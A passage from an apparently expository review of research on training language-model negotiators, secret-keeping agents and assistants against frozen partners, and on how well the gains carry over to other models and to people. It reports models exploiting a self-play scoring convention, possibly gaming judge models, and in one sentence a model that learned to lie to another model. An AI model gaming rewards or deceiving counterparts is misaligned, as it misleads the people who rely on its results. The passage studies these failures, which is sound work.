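| Own points (λ = 0) | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Both players' points (λ = 1) | 0.7 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 11.6 |

Much more of the gain carried over to a new partner than in 2017, probably because the model had more of the basics to learn. Before training, two copies of the model reached a valid agreement in only 6.8% of games. They invented items, contradicted themselves and broke the format. Learning to avoid these mistakes helps with any partner.

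Bargaining skill carried over less well to games with people. Among the λ = 0 games that ended in agreement, self-play scores still rose with training (correlation 0.34), but scores with people did not (−0.04).

A model's performance with people could also fall while its self-play score barely changed. One variant with λ = 0 first learned from games played by GPT-4 and then trained by self-play. Between the second and third rounds, its self-play score went from 5.8 to 5.6, while its score with people fell from 5.8 to 3.6. A model that had started from human games fell only from 5.7 to 5.5 with people.

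The zero-sum version failed outside self-play. To end a game, each player privately submits the items it wants, and the two lists must add up to the whole collection. The model learned to list the other player's share instead of its own. When two copies of the model both do this, their lists still add up, so the game counts a deal. But if a person agrees to take three books and leave the model two hats and a ball, both players list the three books and both score 0. In early tests, about 95% of games with people ended without agreement, and the model did not improve against GPT-4.

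The guarantee for two-player zero-sum games did not help, because this training did not get close to an equilibrium. Few games scored above zero, so the researchers also kept games that scored zero but ended in agreement. This selection favoured anything that made the lists match, including a convention that only a copy of the same model would share.

### A buyer trained against one seller

*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to buy products from a frozen seller based on the same model. The buyer has a secret budget and the seller a secret cost. When a deal is possible, the buyer earns 1 if it pays only the seller's cost and 0 if it pays its whole budget. It also earns 0 if there is no deal, and −1 if it offers more than its budget or breaks the format.

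For one product, with a budget of $56, the untrained buyer opened at $50 and soon agreed to pay the full $56. The trained buyer opened at $10 and paid $30. Over 128 products not used in training, the buyer's average reward against the seller it trained with rose from 0.013 before training to 0.766 after. Against GPT-5.4, a seller it had not faced in training, the reward rose from −0.274 to 0.408.

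On these figures, about 90% of the gain remained when the buyer negotiated with GPT-5.4. However, the paper gives 0.408 both as the average reward and as the share of possible savings the buyer captured when it reached a deal. These can't both be right, because a quarter of the negotiations where a deal was possible ended without one. If 0.408 is the share of savings, the reward was at most about 0.306 and no more than 77% of the gain remained. Either way, the buyer learned much that also worked with GPT-5.4.

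Part of the gain came from the buyer staying within its budget, which helps with any seller, but how hard to push depends more on the seller. Early in training, the buyer made such low offers that the seller kept walking away, and the buyer then learned what this seller would tolerate. Liu and colleagues also told the seller to beg, insult the buyer or refuse almost every offer, and the trained buyer still did better than the untrained one. They did not test the buyer with people, who had walked away from the hard-bargaining model from 2017.

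### Keeping a client's secrets

In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to act for a client, called the principal, without revealing information that the other side could exploit. For example, an agent looking for a flat may have to discuss the rent without revealing the most its client can pay.

The agent knows the task, the facts it may share and the client's secrets. After it replies to the other side's opening message, a second language model plays the opponent. The opponent sees the conversation but not the client's file. It lists the private facts it can infer and writes its next message. A third model, the judge, then gives two scores:

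- Utility, U, is 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, depending on how far the reply advanced the task and protected the client's position.
- Leakage, L, is the share of the secrets that the opponent could recover. Each secret has a weight w of 1, 2 or 3 for how damaging it would be, and a score s from 0 (safe) to 1 (fully revealed). L is the sum of w × s divided by the sum of the weights.

The reward is U − 0.5L, where U is utility and L is leakage, the weighted average of how much each secret is revealed. Suppose the secrets are a maximum rent (weight 3), a moving deadline (weight 2) and a favourite street (weight 1). A reply reveals the deadline, which scores 1, and gives a weak hint about the rent, which scores 0.33. It reveals nothing about the street, which scores 0. Leakage is (3 × 0.33 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0)/6, or about 0.5. If utility is 0.67, the reward is 0.42. A reply that reveals nothing and achieves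 nothing earns 0, so the agent cannot do well by staying silent.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B against a single frozen opponent, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. They then tested both models against Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not used in training.

| Model | Test opponent | Leakage before | Leakage after | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5 (training opponent) | 57.7% | 14.3% | 0.24 | 0.52 |
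| Qwen3-4B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.1% | 16.6% | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5 (training opponent) | 37.0% | 3.7% | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.5% | 6.0% | 0.41 | 0.61 |

With Haiku, the reduction in leakage was 86.5% as large as with the training opponent for Qwen3-4B and 82.5% as large for Llama. Qwen3-4B's reward gain was 79% as large as with the training opponent. Llama's reward gain was slightly larger with Haiku than with the training opponent, and its utility also rose more.

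In one run, Qwen3-4B trained against Haiku instead. In another, it trained without an opponent, and the judge checked each reply directly against the list of secrets. The researchers tested all versions against Qwen3.5. The result for training against Qwen3.5 is an average over three seeds, so it differs slightly from the result above. The other two training methods had one run each.

| Training opponent | Leakage | Utility | Reward |
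|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.7% | 52.5% | 0.24 |
| None, replies checked directly | 41.6% | 54.0% | 0.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.3% | 55.6% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 19.0% | 59.5% | 0.50 |

Training against either opponent improved all three measures, and leakage fell at every checkpoint with both. But training against Haiku raised reward by 0.13, half the 0.26 gain from training against Qwen3.5. Huang and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.5 gave the learner more useful feedback.

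The comparison favours the Qwen3.5-trained model, however, because both models were tested with Qwen3.5, its training opponent. In the first table, Qwen3-4B's reward gain was 0.06 smaller with Haiku than with its training opponent. A similar advantage here would explain about half of the 0.13 gap between the two runs. Testing the Haiku-trained model with Haiku would help show how much of the gap comes from this advantage, but the study does not include that test.

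Chance differences between runs may also contribute. The models also trained on a second task with no live opponent, in which they had to choose between options despite misleading evidence. The Haiku-trained model scored 0.14 lower on that task too, about 1.5 times the standard deviation across the three Qwen3.5 runs. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 18-point leakage gap, which is about 3.5 times the standard deviation for leakage.

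Both test opponents were ordinary models following a prompt. A harder test would use an opponent trained to extract secrets from the finished agent, much as attackers were trained against KataGo.

### Simulated users and real ones

Assistants also train with models that simulate their users. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of a small Qwen model with different simulated users and kept everything else the same. One simulator was a larger Qwen model told to role-play a person. Another was the same model fine-tuned on messages real people had sent to chatbots. They used a third, fine-tuned on later messages, only for testing. Judge models rated the conversations, and this report gives their ratings on a scale from 0 to 100.

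| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-player | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Held-out fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the role-player gained 20.0 points with its training partner and 11.9 with the held-out simulator, or about 60% as much. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator gained about as much with the held-out simulator as with its training partner.

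Suh and colleagues then had 283 people work on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side and choose the better reply at each turn. People preferred the role-player's assistant to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is not a detectable improvement. They preferred the other trained assistant to the untrained one 58.1% of the time (95% confidence interval 54.3% to 61.8%).

The test with a held-out simulator therefore ranked the two trained assistants correctly, but it showed a large gain for the assistant trained with the role-player that people did not notice. The sizes of the gains cannot be compared directly, because simulator scores and human choices measure different things and people did only writing tasks. Both assistants may also have learned to produce what the judge models score highly.

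Role-playing models tend to be easier to work with than people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 of them with 451 people on the same customer-service tasks. It found that the models behaved more alike, offered more information at the start and objected less when something went wrong. In *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a GPT-5.5 agent completed 63.6% of tasks with real users, but 82.4% to 84.4% when leading commercial models played the user.

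Phan and colleagues trained a user simulator on human conversations and on behaviour such as withholding information or changing requirements. They then froze the simulator and used it to train agents. These agents did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user when tested with each of nine simulators that neither group had trained with.

Making a simulator less predictable can also help. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), one agent trained with a simulator that nearly always chose its most likely words, and another trained with the same simulator set to vary its wording more. The first agent earned higher rewards in training but did worse in the final test.

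Training with a role-player can still produce a model that works well with people. *CollabLLM* (2025) used simulated users to estimate how each reply would affect the rest of the conversation, and rewarded the model for replies that helped later on. In a study with 201 people, the trained model increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. These gains may depend on the reward as well as the simulator.

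### How much one or two held-out models can show

A failure with a held-out model is easier to interpret than a success. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained sellers to negotiate contracts with several terms against two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. They tested the sellers with two buyers not used in training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Scores could range from −0.3 for no deal to 1.

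One small seller, trained at an unusually high learning rate, improved its average score across the two buyers by 0.050. But it scored 0.175 higher with Terra than with Claude, while the gap for other sellers of the same size was between 0.032 and 0.079. If the untrained seller's gap was also in that range, training raised the score with Terra by about 0.10 to 0.12 and left the score with Claude unchanged or slightly lower. Testing only with Terra would have made the seller look much better at negotiating in general. Because the experiment used only one model from each company, it cannot show whether the difference between buyers came from the company or the particular model.

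If the seller had succeeded with both buyers, that would have shown that it had not learned only to exploit OpenAI's models. It could still have been exploiting habits that most language models share, because they learn from much of the same text and developers then train them in similar ways to be helpful. A seller that relies on buyers being patient could do well with every model in the test and still lose human customers. A model that had learned to lie to GPT-5-nano might well have deceived GPT-OSS-120B too, since both accepted false claims about the rules.

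Models also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of tests and 42% on another. Agreement was higher between related models and between more accurate ones. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, even though different companies developed the models.

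A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose researchers use held-out models to estimate how an agent will do with people, and the errors in these estimates have a correlation of ρ between any two models. If the errors are equally large on average, a test with k models is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent tests. With ρ = 0.78, two models are worth 1.12 independent tests and ten are worth 1.25. Even an unlimited number would be worth less than 1.3. Errors in forecasting may be more or less alike than behaviour in negotiations, so these numbers are only an illustration. But they suggest that adding a different kind of partner can be more useful than adding another similar model.

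The test partner could be a simulator fine-tuned on human messages, an opponent trained to exploit the agent, or a person. Tests with people don't have to be very large. In Suh and colleagues' study, at least 90 people compared each pair of assistants, which was enough to detect an eight-point preference.
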